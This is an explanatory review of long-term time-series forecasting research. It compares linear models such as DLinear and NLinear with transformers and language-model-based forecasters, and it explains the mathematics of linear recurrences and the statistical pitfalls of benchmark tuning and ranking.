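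Ilbert and colleagues then fixed the attention so that each variate attended only to itself, and SAMformer did much worse. Liang and colleagues had made the same replacement in iTransformer, which also applies attention across variates, and found little change. The two networks differ in other ways, but training is an obvious possible explanation for the different results. If removing a badly trained part does little harm, that shows the part was useless as trained, but not whether it would help if it were trained better.

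SAMformer's main results table includes no one-layer linear model. The errors reported in 2022 for NLinear, one such model, are lower than SAMformer's in 20 of the 32 comparisons, even though SAMformer used a longer input window (512 steps against 336). On Exchange-Rate at 96 days, SAMformer's error of 0.161 is twice the error from repeating the last value. Better training seems to have brought a small transformer roughly level with a linear layer, which is a real improvement but not yet a reason to prefer the transformer.

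### Forecasters built on language models

By 2024, several teams were using pretrained language models to forecast, on the theory that a model trained on sequences of words might also handle sequences of numbers well. Usually, a small input layer converts patches of the series into inputs the language model accepts, and an output layer converts the result into a forecast. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024), Tan, Merrill and colleagues tested three such systems. Time-LLM uses LLaMA, with about seven billion parameters, and keeps its weights frozen during training. OneFitsAll and CALF use the much smaller GPT-2 and adjust it slightly.

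"Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?" tested three forecasting systems built on language models, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, against three simplified versions of each. One version removed the language model, and the other two replaced it with either a single attention layer or a single transformer block, trained from scratch. Thirteen datasets and two error measures gave 26 comparisons per system. The best of the three simplified versions beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

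Choosing the best of three affects the result here, as it did with the three linear models of 2022. In the published scores, simply deleting the language model lowered the error in 16 of 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 18 for CALF and 13 for OneFitsAll. The team also adjusted the learning rate or batch size for some of the simplified versions, while the originals kept their published settings. Time-LLM did worse in the team's runs than in its own paper. With that paper's mean squared errors, the simplified versions win on only two of the eight datasets it covers. The claim that these systems improve without their language models is therefore weakly supported.

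It is much harder to dispute that the language models added little accuracy for the computing time they required. On the Weather dataset, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simplified versions took about two. Its average error was 0.243 with or without LLaMA. Tan and colleagues also gave CALF's copy of GPT-2 random weights and trained it from scratch, which erases anything learned from text. Of four variants, this one scored best in 8 of 16 comparisons and the original in 3. Shuffling the input reduced accuracy about as much with a language model as without one.

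Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, object that such a test would miss even a useful component. They built three networks with the GPT-2 architecture. One was trained on text, another was trained on a large collection of time series, and the third passed its input through almost unchanged. They froze all three and trained only the input and output layers on one small benchmark at a time. The three networks had about the same errors. Even the one trained on time series looked useless, because the input and output layers could fit a small dataset by themselves.

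This is a strong objection to generalizing from Tan and colleagues' removals, but Zhang and colleagues' next experiment gives little support for using language models in forecasting. They trained the input and output layers on about 100 million samples from other sources, then tested on datasets the system had never seen. On Electricity, the error was 0.921 for the pass-through network, 0.263 with GPT-2 and 0.198 for a network of the same design trained entirely on time series. GPT-2 clearly helped, but a network trained on just 15 to 50 million samples of time series could match it, and larger language models did no better overall.

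*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about LLMs. The researchers trained on 55 datasets together and tested on ten of these and seven new ones. With a frozen GPT-2, the system had a lower error than either ablated version on six of the ten training datasets and six of the seven new ones. The benefit was largest where the data shift over time. On NASDAQ stock data, the error was 0.735 with GPT-2 and 1.854 without it, but on Traffic it was slightly higher with GPT-2 (0.401) than without it (0.377).

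Their results also show that the apparent value of pretraining depends heavily on the choice of ablation. A frozen GPT-2 with random weights had a higher mean absolute error than no GPT-2 at all on all 17 datasets, presumably because it garbled the signal and training could not change its weights to correct this. Anyone who used it as the only comparison would greatly overstate the value of pretraining. When the team let the random network train, it did better than no GPT-2 on 14 of the 17 datasets.

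Qiu and colleagues also report that their system does better on most unseen datasets than several models trained only on time series, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But Qiu and colleagues used those rival models as published. Zhang and colleagues trained the rivals on the same data as their own model, so their comparison is fairer on this point. Qiu and colleagues' system also receives a written description of each dataset, which a version without a language model has no obvious way to use. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence mixed and warns that an experiment that removes a language model and also changes the preprocessing or tuning tests a different system.

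### Testing combinations

One way to account for interactions between a model's parts is to test many combinations of them. In *TIMERECIPE* (2026), Zhao, Ni and colleagues divided forecasting models into interchangeable modules: normalisation, decomposition into trend and remainder, the embedding, the type of network, and whether the network mixes information across time or across variates. They ran more than 10,000 experiments on over 100 combinations, including the designs of Informer, Autoformer, PatchTST and DLinear.

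In 92 of 102 forecasting tasks, some new combination beat the best existing design, with an average error reduction of 5.4%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the existing designs were among the candidates and the winner could not do worse than they did. Picking the best of a hundred after seeing the scores also favours combinations that scored well by luck. A fairer test is whether the results help with a new task. The team trained a simple model to recommend combinations from a dataset's properties and tried it on four new tasks. On each task, at least one of its top three recommendations beat the best existing design, but on one unemployment series another of the three had an error about 30% higher than that design's.

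No module was best everywhere. Transformers tended to do well when the variates were strongly correlated and seasonality was strong. On the ETT datasets, the best models mostly combined patches with simpler networks, while on Electricity they were transformers that treat each variate as a unit. Normalising each window helped on many of the standard benchmarks but hurt on a California traffic dataset. Decomposition helped with multivariate data when the series shifted little, but with single series when they shifted a lot. Zhao and colleagues have no explanation for this. They kept every link with a p-value of 0.05 or less. About one in twenty tests would pass that threshold by chance, so some of these patterns may not hold up on other data.

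## Why a linear map is hard to beat on periodic data

The removal experiments suggest that the transformers' extra parts added little on these benchmarks, but they don't explain why one matrix does so well. Part of the reason is that a linear rule with the right weights continues a regular cycle exactly, so no other model can do better on clean periodic data. On noisy data, models differ mainly in how well they average out the noise.

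### A daily cycle from two past values

Suppose a quantity follows a smooth daily wave around zero and someone measures it every hour. The wave advances 15 degrees an hour, and every value satisfies

x(t+1) = 2 cos(15°) x(t) − x(t−1)

where 2 cos(15°) is about 1.932. At the peak, the current value is 1 and the previous one was 0.966, so the next is 1.932 × 1 − 0.966 = 0.966. An hour later the inputs are 0.966 and 1, and the rule gives 0.866, which is again correct. It works for a wave of any height and with its peak at any hour, because the two inputs already contain that information.

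Applying the rule twice gives the value two hours ahead, 2.732x(t) − 1.932x(t−1). The value at every later hour is also a fixed weighted sum of x(t) and x(t−1). The weights for each hour go in one row of the matrix W, so a single matrix can forecast all 720 steps of a horizon exactly.

Similar rules exist for many other series.

| Series | Next value | Characteristic roots |
|---|---|---|
| Constant level | x(t) | 1 |
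| Straight line | 2x(t) − x(t−1) | 1, 1 |
| Growth of 10% a step | 1.1x(t) | 1.1 |
| Smooth daily wave | 1.932x(t) − x(t−1) | 0.966 ± 0.259i |
| Any pattern that repeats every 24 hours | x(t−23) | 24 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius one |

Replacing x(t) with rᵗ and solving for r gives the characteristic roots. For the daily wave, the equation is r² − 1.932r + 1 = 0, which has two complex solutions. A root's size determines whether its part of the series grows (above one), fades (below one) or persists (exactly one). Its angle, here 15 degrees, is how far the wave advances per step.

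When two series are added together, the sum has the roots of both, and an exact rule needs one past value per root. A 24-hour wave plus a 12-hour wave has four roots, and the rule is

x(t+1) = 3.664x(t) − 5.346x(t−1) + 3.664x(t−2) − x(t−3)

According to *Basic Singular Spectrum Analysis and Forecasting with R* (2012), the series that obey such rules are the sums of products of polynomials, exponentials and sinusoids. These sums cover most of what forecasters mean by trend and seasonality.

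Li, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, prove that a linear layer can forecast any repeating pattern exactly if the look-back window covers at least one period. The matrix copies the matching value from an earlier cycle. If the window covers several cycles, any weighted sum of the matching values also works, as long as the weights sum to one. The weights they trained on ETTh1 had a clear 24-step pattern, so the layer seems to work roughly this way on real data.

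The two-value rule forecasts poorly when the data is noisy. Suppose each reading is the daily wave plus independent noise with variance 1. No forecast of the next reading can have an expected squared error below 1. The two-value rule multiplies the noise in its two inputs by 1.932 and −1, so its expected squared error is 1 + 1.932² + 1² = 5.73. Copying the value from 24 hours ago gives 2. Averaging the same hour over the past four days gives 1.25, and over the past fourteen days 1.07. Four and fourteen days are the 96-step and 336-step windows of the 2022 dispute, so averaging probably explains part of what the linear models gained from the longer window.

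### DLinear and NLinear as ordinary regression

Two short proofs show how little the variants of the linear model differ. DLinear's moving average is itself a multiplication by a fixed matrix A, so the trend of a window x is Ax and the remainder is (I − A)x, where I is the identity matrix. With one learned matrix for each part, the forecast is

W₁Ax + W₂(I − A)x = [W₁A + W₂(I − A)]x

The bracket is a single matrix, so every DLinear model is a Linear model. Conversely, setting W₁ = W₂ = W gives the bracket the value W, so DLinear can also represent every Linear model. (Both also add a constant to each forecast step, which changes nothing in the argument.)

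NLinear subtracts the last value before the linear layer and adds it back afterwards, which changes only the weight on that value. If a row of W sums to s, that weight increases by 1 − s, and the row now sums to one. In the earlier example, the weights 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.5 and 0.5, which give the same forecast of 11 for the window (10, 12). NLinear can represent any matrix whose rows sum to one, because the correction for such a matrix is zero. It is therefore linear regression with the restriction that each row sums to one, which is why its forecasts follow shifts in level.

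Toner and Darlow prove both results and extend them to other models in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (ICML 2024). FITS, which applies a linear layer to the frequencies of a series, can represent the same forecasts as Linear if it keeps all frequencies and the window is roughly as long as the horizon or longer. RLinear subtracts each window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps after the forecast. The rows of its linear map sum to one, as in NLinear, and its constants scale with the window's standard deviation.

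In the 2022 scores, DLinear's error on the influenza data at 24 weeks was 14% higher than Linear's. The two models can represent exactly the same forecasts, so the gap must come from training.

Training by small steps is also unnecessary here. The mean squared error of a linear model has a single lowest value, and a formula gives the weights that reach it. If the columns of X are the training windows and the columns of Y the values that followed, the solution (leaving out the constants) is

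W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

A linear map can be fitted by ordinary least squares, which needs no learning rate, random start or stopping rule. Toner and Darlow compared this method with gradient-trained linear models on eight datasets at four horizons, and it did better in 23 of the 32 settings. The other models were all linear too, so this isn't evidence about transformers. Many of the margins were also tiny. On Electricity at 96 steps, every model had an error of 0.133 or 0.134.

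Normalisation mattered more than the choice between the formula and gradient descent. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, least squares had an error of 0.900 on raw windows and 0.380 on normalised ones. The unrestricted formula finds the best weights for the training period, but they can perform badly if the level of the series then shifts. Plain least squares also has no penalty on large weights, unlike the ridge regression that other researchers tuned for these benchmarks in 2026.

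### Trends and cycles of different lengths

In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a linear layer fitted a sine wave well but did badly on a straight line. They conclude that linear models cannot capture unbounded trends. But the rule 2x(t) − x(t−1) continues a straight line exactly, so the problem must be in how the layer learns its weights rather than in what it can represent. If training produces a row of weights that sums to 0.99, the forecast loses 1% of the level. This error is small near zero but reaches 1 at a level of 100, and a rising series keeps moving away from the levels in the training data. Normalising each window avoids this, and the same layer then predicted the line accurately.

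Variates with different periods are harder to forecast if they all share one matrix. Li and colleagues prove that an exact solution exists when the window is at least as long as the least common multiple of the periods, which is 552 hours for periods of 23 and 24 hours. In principle, a much shorter window is enough. The two patterns have 23 and 24 characteristic roots and share one of them, so a rule with 46 past values continues both. But that rule gives 45 of the values a weight of 1 or −1, so it multiplies the variance of the noise by 45, whereas copying the value from 552 hours ago leaves the variance unchanged. A shared matrix with a short window can therefore be useless on real, noisy data even if it forecasts clean data perfectly.

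Li and colleagues tested a shared linear layer on simulated sine waves. It did well with two variates but got worse as they added more periods. Using a longer input window or a separate matrix for each variate helped. On real weather data at 96 steps, separate matrices cut the error from 0.175 to 0.146, below the 0.155 of the transformer PatchTST. On Electricity, the error fell from 0.140 to 0.134, about level with PatchTST's 0.133. Li and colleagues attribute these gains to the variates having different periods. Differences in noise might explain the gains just as well, since temperature and humidity both follow a daily cycle but may not be equally noisy.

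### Noise and spurious roots

A long window also gives a model room to learn things that aren't there. The daily wave obeys not only its two-value rule but also infinitely many longer ones, for example

x(t+1) = 2.432x(t) − 1.966x(t−1) + 0.5x(t−2)

This rule has the same two roots and an additional one at 0.5. Both rules are exact on a clean wave, but on a noisy one the longer rule raises the variance from the old noise from 4.7 to 10.0. *On signal and extraneous roots in Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2010) calls the additional roots extraneous because they don't affect the form of the series. They can still ruin a forecast. *On the choice of parameters in Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2010) warns that extraneous roots larger than one are the most dangerous, since their contribution grows without limit. With a root of 1.05, an error of 0.01 grows to about 1.08 after 96 iterated steps. A direct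 forecaster avoids this compounding, but it can still learn weights that fit noise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting*, apply this older theory to the linear models in the dispute. In an example from their conference slides, weights that forecast 0.01t² + sin t exactly also forecast t + cos t, whose roots are among those of the first series. The same weights fail on cos 1.1t, which has a slightly different frequency and therefore different roots. A linear model can thus forecast series it was not trained on, but only if their cycles have the lengths it learned.

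The same work shows that the error noise causes in the fitted weights shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the length of the training record, so halving it takes four times as much data. The extra squared error in the forecast falls faster, in proportion to 1/N, because it depends on the square of the weight error. Still, the result suggests that small datasets leave room for improvement even within linear models.

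To suppress the noise, Wang and colleagues propose a training method called Root Purge. The model makes a forecast, and the method treats the forecast's errors as an estimate of the noise. It then feeds those errors back into the model as if they were a new series. Noise has no predictable future, so the ideal output is zero, and training penalises anything else:

‖Y − G(X)‖² + λ‖G(Y − G(X))‖²

Here G is the linear model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also trims or pads the errors to the length of the window. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the penalty reduced the error from 0.375 to 0.359. On ETTm1 and ETTm2, which have four times as many time steps, it made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. But it also made almost no difference on ETTh2, which is as small as ETTh1. In the main comparison with other models, the team chose among three values of λ by their error on the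 test period. This leakage makes narrow wins over other models hard to interpret.

### What theory says about attention

So far the mathematics explains why linear models do well, but not why transformers do worse. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, study the second question on autoregressive data, where each value is a fixed weighted sum of the previous p values plus fresh random noise. The best possible forecast is that weighted sum, and its expected squared error equals the variance of the noise, so no model can beat linear regression on such data. The remaining question is whether attention can match it.

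They analyse linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax step. With one layer, the forecast has the form

forecast = bᵀGAx

where x holds the last p values, and b and A are learned. G is a table of average products of nearby values in the window, so it measures how strongly values a given distance apart move together. The layer thus computes the weights on x from the window itself. In any finite window, G varies by chance, and so do the weights, whereas linear regression can use the correct fixed weights every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the attention layer's expected error is therefore strictly higher for every window length n, even with the best possible b and A. When the noise is Gaussian, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

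The proof depends on every series following the same rule. Suppose instead that half the series follow x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + noise and the other half x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + noise. The best single weight for both groups is zero, and its expected error is 5.3 times the noise variance. Linear attention can use G to detect whether neighbouring values tend to have the same sign, and with a long window its error comes close to the noise variance. A separate regression for each series would still be best, but attention beats a single linear map shared by all of them. The theorem therefore has little bearing on models that forecast many different kinds of series.

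Real transformers also have parts that the proof leaves out. Many have a direct linear path from input to output. SAMformer's small test network has one, so it can match linear regression exactly. The linear-attention model has no such path, because the position that holds its forecast starts at zero. Zhou and colleagues also leave out the feed-forward layers, which they think may matter a good deal in forecasting. In their tests on simulated data, softmax attention did slightly better than linear attention but never better than least squares. Adding layers of linear attention also helped, up to about the level of least squares. These experiments agree with the theorem, but no model could have beaten a linear one on the data they used.

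Zhou and colleagues also prove that iterated forecasts collapse to the mean. This is mostly a property of the data. If each value is 0.9 times the last plus noise, even the best possible forecast loses half its advantage over predicting the mean after 3.3 steps. The proof assumes that all roots are smaller than one in magnitude, so every pattern fades without new noise. A lasting daily cycle has roots of magnitude exactly one, and its forecast does not collapse. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the strongly seasonal series on which linear models did well.

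### Chaotic systems

In theory, a linear baseline should be strong when the cycles in the data keep the same length, the window covers the longest of them, and the training record is long enough to average out the noise. Electricity and Traffic, with their daily and weekly cycles, fit this description well. A linear baseline should be weak where the effect of a past value depends on the current state of the system, because its matrix applies fixed weights to past values whatever that state is.

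Chaotic systems are a good test because they follow exact equations, yet tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 methods, including DLinear, NLinear and a transformer based on Informer, on 135 such systems. The best methods were large general-purpose networks, among them the transformer. For each system, the best model's forecast stayed accurate for 14 Lyapunov times on average, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The linear models did comparatively well among the classical methods but were not among the leaders. The transformer did much better than they did, although the same architecture had lost to a linear model on electricity data.

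This is some evidence for large models but not specifically for attention, since the strongest performer, N-BEATS, doesn't use it. The design may also have put the linear models at a disadvantage, because they depend heavily on long look-back windows. Gilpin sampled each system at 100 points per main cycle and tried windows of 2 to 50 points, so neither the linear models nor the transformer received more than half a cycle.

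Forecasting chaos doesn't necessarily require a large network. One of the stronger methods, nonlinear vector autoregression, is a linear regression on past values and their products. It was competitive using about a hundredth of the training time, partly because the equations of most of the 135 systems contain such products. Methods that build in some physics did better than most of the large networks when there was little training data, but fell behind as the data grew.

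Copying is also a strong baseline for chaotic systems, if the distance it copies from can vary. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) searched each series for the earlier stretch that best matched its last few values, then used what followed that stretch as the forecast. On the same 135 systems, with 512 past values, this method had a lower average error than any of the pretrained forecasters they tested. The seasonal naive forecast always copies from a fixed distance, which suits a daily cycle. A chaotic system comes close to its earlier states at irregular intervals, so the distance has to be found again for each forecast. For such data, this search is a much fairer baseline than a linear map.

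## The transformers' reply and re-runs with equal tuning

Researchers who still believed in transformers answered the 2022 result with new designs and new comparisons. The best new designs did beat DLinear, though usually by less than the headline figures suggest. Many later papers also gave DLinear a short look-back window, which Zeng and colleagues had already found to hurt it, so the model that had exposed weak baselines became one. From 2025 on, several teams re-ran the main models with the same tuning effort for each. (Errors below are mean squared errors unless stated otherwise.)

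### PatchTST

Nie and colleagues posted PatchTST in November 2022, six months after the first linear model. The transformer cuts each window into patches of 16 time steps that start 8 steps apart, so a window of 336 steps gives 42 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch into a list of numbers, the model adds a position code, and self-attention compares patches instead of single time steps. That takes 42² = 1,764 comparisons instead of 112,896, which makes a long window practical. On the Traffic dataset, patches cut the running time from 10,040 seconds to 464.

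PatchTST also forecasts each variate separately, using the same weights for all of them, an approach called channel independence. Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer instead merge all the variates at a time step into one list of numbers. Finally, PatchTST normalises each window by its mean and standard deviation, as RLinear does.

The paper's headline reduction of 20% to 21% in mean squared error is relative to the older transformers. PatchTST with a 336-step window had a lower error than DLinear in 30 of 32 comparisons, but most of the margins were smaller. Averaged over the four horizons, the reduction was 9% on Traffic, 7% on Weather, 3% on Electricity and about 1% on ETTh1 and ETTm1. It was much larger on ETTh2 (23%) and ILI (29%).

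Those two large gains depend partly on which linear model PatchTST is compared with. Both datasets shift in level between the training and test periods. PatchTST and NLinear correct for this shift, but DLinear does not. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, the published errors are 0.605 for DLinear, 0.394 for NLinear and 0.379 for PatchTST, so PatchTST's lead is 37% over DLinear but only 4% over NLinear. On ILI at 24 weeks, its lead is 31% over DLinear and 10% over NLinear.

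Nie and colleagues also removed the patches and the channel independence separately. The table gives the errors at a horizon of 96 steps.

| Version | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.367 |
| Without patches | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.397 |
| Variates merged | 0.168 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| Without patches, variates merged | 0.177 | 0.205 | out of memory |
| DLinear | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.410 |

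Merging the variates in PatchTST raised its error by 51% on Electricity and 62% on Traffic, while removing the patches raised it by only 5% and 8%. In the 2022 comparison, the linear models applied one shared matrix to each variate separately, while the transformers they beat merged the variates. With merged variates, PatchTST did about as badly on Traffic as FEDformer, despite its 336-step window. The 2022 gap on these two datasets may therefore have come as much from merging as from attention.

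The length of the window still mattered. Without patches, PatchTST's error on Traffic was 0.518 with 96 steps and 0.397 with 336. When the team took a window of 380 steps and kept only every fourth value, the error was 0.447. That model received the same number of values as the 96-step version and did better because its values reached further back.

PatchTST's lead over DLinear is weak evidence for attention itself, since Liang and colleagues later found that replacing the model's attention weights made little difference on most datasets. Nie and colleagues also argue that transformers can learn from tasks that are too complex for a linear model. They hid 40% of the patches, trained PatchTST to fill them in, and then trained it to forecast. With a 512-step window, this pretraining cut the error at 96 steps from 0.360 to 0.352 on Traffic and from 0.149 to 0.144 on Weather. The gains are small,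 but pretraining on many datasets at once came later.

### Hugging Face's rebuttal

For its 2023 blog post "Yes, Transformers are Effective for Time Series Forecasting" (published in Chinese as *Transformer 模型能够有效地进行时间序列预测 (使用 Autoformer)*), Hugging Face trained small transformers to forecast 24 steps ahead on the Traffic dataset and measured their mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Some versions handled one series at a time, with shared weights, and others handled all series together.

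| Model | One series at a time | All series together |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.876 | 1.046 |
| Autoformer | 0.910 | not tested |
| Informer | 0.924 | 1.131 |
| DLinear | 0.965 | not tested |

Autoformer also beat DLinear on Electricity (0.751 against 0.831) and Exchange-Rate (1.087 against 1.690). The post presents this as a comparison at equal size and in the same setting.

The settings were unequal in ways that matter for a linear model. On Traffic, DLinear received only the last 48 hours of data. On a Friday night, those hours cover Thursday and Friday, so the input does not show that the next day is Saturday. The transformers also received the hour and the day of the week, and the published code gives Autoformer values from before the 48-hour window. Hugging Face acknowledges that DLinear could not distinguish weekdays from weekends, and that a linear model with a long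 enough window could.

The experiment shows that a transformer with calendar inputs can beat a linear model without them when the window is short. This is useful because calendar inputs are readily available and a plain linear layer has no way to use them. But it is weak evidence about the 2022 claim, which concerned long horizons and long windows. The most informative result may be that handling all the series together raised the original transformer's error by 0.170, almost twice its lead over DLinear. This agrees with PatchTST's results on merged variates.

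### iTransformer and the 96-step window

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *iTransformer*, argued that earlier teams had applied attention along the wrong dimension. Their model turns the whole window of each variate into one list of numbers. For Electricity this gives 321 lists, one per customer, and attention compares customers rather than hours. Small feed-forward networks then process each customer's list, and a final layer turns it into a forecast. The layers that handle time read the entire window at once, much as a linear forecaster does. The model needs no position code because each time step in the window has its own weights.

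Liu and colleagues gave every model in their comparison a window of 96 steps. The table compares their results with those Nie and colleagues list for a window of 336, averaged over the four horizons.

| Dataset | iTransformer, 96 | PatchTST, 96 | DLinear, 96 | PatchTST, 336 | DLinear, 336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.178 | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.166 |
| Traffic | 0.428 | 0.481 | 0.625 | 0.396 | 0.434 |
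| Weather | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.265 | 0.230 | 0.246 |

When every model was given 96 time steps of input, iTransformer's error was 32% below DLinear's on Traffic and 16% below it on Electricity. But with 336 steps, DLinear's error was within 1% of iTransformer's published 96-step result on Traffic and lower on Electricity and Weather. PatchTST with 336 steps beat iTransformer's published results on all three datasets. Comparing 336 steps with 96 is unfair to iTransformer, which might also improve with a longer window. Even at 96 steps, linear models had the lowest errors on two of the seven dataset groups: DLinear on Exchange-Rate and RLinear on the ETT average.

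The usual reason for a common window is fairness, since every model then gets the same information. This makes sense when a forecaster has only four days of data, for example from a newly installed meter. But the benchmark datasets hold months or years of history, so the short window put DLinear at an unfair disadvantage, as critics said the unequal windows of 2022 had done to the transformers.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared the errors published for DLinear on one task, Weather at 96 steps. The error is 0.195 or 0.196 in papers with uniform settings and 0.176 in papers that tuned DLinear or copied a tuned score. Their own tuning lowered it to 0.168. A new model with an error of 0.180 would look 8% better than DLinear in a paper that used the 0.196 score, but 7% worse in one that used 0.168.

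### Forty trials for every model

Brigato and colleagues then re-ran five models on 14 datasets from energy, economics, transport, health and the environment. The models were DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer (a network without attention that works at several time resolutions) and TimeXer (a transformer with attention across both patches and variates). For each model they searched over windows from 96 to 512 steps, learning rates, and, where the model has them, layer counts and sizes. Each search was limited to 40 trials. They kept the setting with the lowest validation error, trained it again from three random starts, and only then measured the test error. They trained more than 3,500 networks in total.

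iTransformer had the lowest average error, 0.570, followed by TimeXer (0.712), PatchTST (0.738) and DLinear (0.797). Most of its lead came from one dataset, MotorImagery, where its error was 1.69 and the others' ranged from 3.65 to 4.59. Without that dataset iTransformer was still first, but its lead over DLinear fell from 29% to 4%. TimeMixer's average was 2,408, because training failed badly on Exchange-Rate in at least one run. One dataset can clearly dominate an average of this kind.

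The choice of horizons changed which model won. Brigato and colleagues averaged each model's error on six of the datasets, leaving out one of the four horizons at a time. TimeXer had the lowest average when they dropped 96 or 192 steps, DLinear when they dropped 336, and iTransformer when they dropped 720. DLinear's win looks like an accident. Its four averages imply an error of about 0.68 at 336 steps and 0.47 at 720, though error should normally grow as forecasts reach further ahead. One or two bad results at 336 steps would explain this, and dropping that horizon removes them.

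A model's win rate also depends on how results are grouped. In the iTransformer paper, the model wins 33% of the individual comparisons. Averaging over horizons and treating the four ETT datasets as one raises its win rate to 71%.

The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models on 14 datasets, with about 5,000 networks trained for the searches. It reaches the same general conclusion, that small changes in the set-up change which model appears best. The detailed figures above and the significance tests below come from the 2025 preprint.

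### The best of 40 equal settings

It matters that the team chose settings on the validation data. Suppose someone tries 40 settings that are all equally good, and each measured error contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Each setting has a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 1.96σ better than its true quality, so on average one of the 40 will. The expected advantage of the best score, in units of σ, is

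E(best of n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw falls below z. For n = 40 this gives 2.16, or about 2.2 standard deviations. For n = 5 it gives 1.16. A team that tries 40 settings of its own model and 5 of a rival's, and reports the best test score of each, can therefore expect to win by one standard deviation when the models are equally good.

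On ETTh1, Ilbert and colleagues found that the error varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 0.031 under ordinary training and 0.003 under their method. If the noise between settings were as large, picking the best of 40 settings would lower the reported error by 0.067 under ordinary training and 0.006 under their method. Even 0.006 is twice the 0.003 improvement that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto questioned.

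Choosing settings on validation data and reporting the error on test data removes this advantage if the noise in the two sets is independent. In real searches, similar settings tend to have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller than calculated. Some settings are also better than others, so part of the gain from tuning is real.

The bias is harmless when it favours methods that lose anyway. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that take interventions into account, includes simple regression baselines. Minimal tuning raised their skill scores by 7 to 9 points, but the team picked the tuned versions by their test scores and states that they "are not valid baselines". Even with that advantage, tuned XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, only matched two pretrained models and scored well below several others, so fair tuning could hardly have reversed the result.

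### Significance tests across datasets

Brigato and colleagues ranked the five models on each dataset and compared their average ranks, to reduce the influence of any single dataset. If the models were equally good, each would average a rank of 3. By mean squared error, the averages ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, and DLinear's was the worst.

The team then added a sixth model of its own, iPatch, which combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank, which many papers would present as a new state of the art. A Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With N datasets, k models and average ranks R₁ to R_k, its statistic is

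χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

The average ranks were 3.71, 3.50, 3.71, 3.57, 3.43 and 3.07. Their squares sum to 73.79. Subtracting 73.5 and multiplying by 4 gives a statistic of 1.14, which would have to exceed about 11.1 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the ranks were random, differences at least this large would occur 95% of the time (p = 0.95).

This is good evidence against announcing a winner, but it does not prove that the models are equal. Fourteen datasets are too few to detect moderate differences reliably. In a sign test, which counts wins, the team treated 11 wins out of 14 as significant. A model that was better on 70% of all datasets would reach 11 wins only about 36% of the time, so the test would usually miss a difference that many users would care about.

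Ranks also leave out the size of the differences, so iTransformer's large lead on MotorImagery counts the same as a lead in the fourth decimal place. An average rank near the middle can also hide large differences between datasets. DLinear was clearly first on three datasets, including Australian rainfall, and last on five, including ETTh2. Someone whose data resembles one of these datasets has good reason to prefer one model over another.

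Brigato and colleagues offer one positive finding as an example of a well-supported claim, but the evidence for it is also weak. In their tests, iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, with a reported p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided value is 0.057. With 15 pairs of models to compare, chance alone would produce about one result this lopsided.

Variation between training runs is a separate problem. *Unveiling the limitations of transformer models in time series forecasting* (2026) compared transformers with the 2022 linear models under different random starts and data splits. The transformers generally did worse, and their results varied significantly more. Picking the best run helps a model more when its results vary more, so reporting only best runs will tend to favor transformers.

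### Tuning the window for each model

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, focused on the lookback window. They gave each model 20 tuning trials per dataset and horizon, with windows from 96 to 720 steps, chose settings by validation error, and averaged results over five random starts. They also kept the final test batch, which some earlier code discarded. Several models came in two versions, one that treats variates separately and one that combines them.

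The versions that treat variates separately did best with a 96-step window in only 11% of cases. The versions that combine variates did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. Abdelmalak and colleagues suggest that a model given only one variate needs a longer history to make up for the missing information. A fixed window of 96 steps therefore favours models like iTransformer over models like PatchTST and DLinear, and can reverse their ranking.

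With tuned windows, PatchTST had the best average rank across the seven standard datasets, at 2.14 among ten versions, while DLinear averaged 5.43. DLinear was almost level with PatchTST on ETTh1 (0.423 against 0.422) and Electricity (0.162 against 0.159) but well behind on ETTh2 (0.507 against 0.365).

These results look less favourable to DLinear than those of Brigato and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the search itself. DLinear's tuned error on Weather was 0.289, while the 2022 models with a fixed 336-step window averaged 0.246. PatchTST's tuned error was 0.245, above its published 0.230. A search that produces higher errors than the published defaults has not found each model's best settings. Giving every model the same number of trials is fairer than giving every model the same window, but it guarantees little if the number is small.

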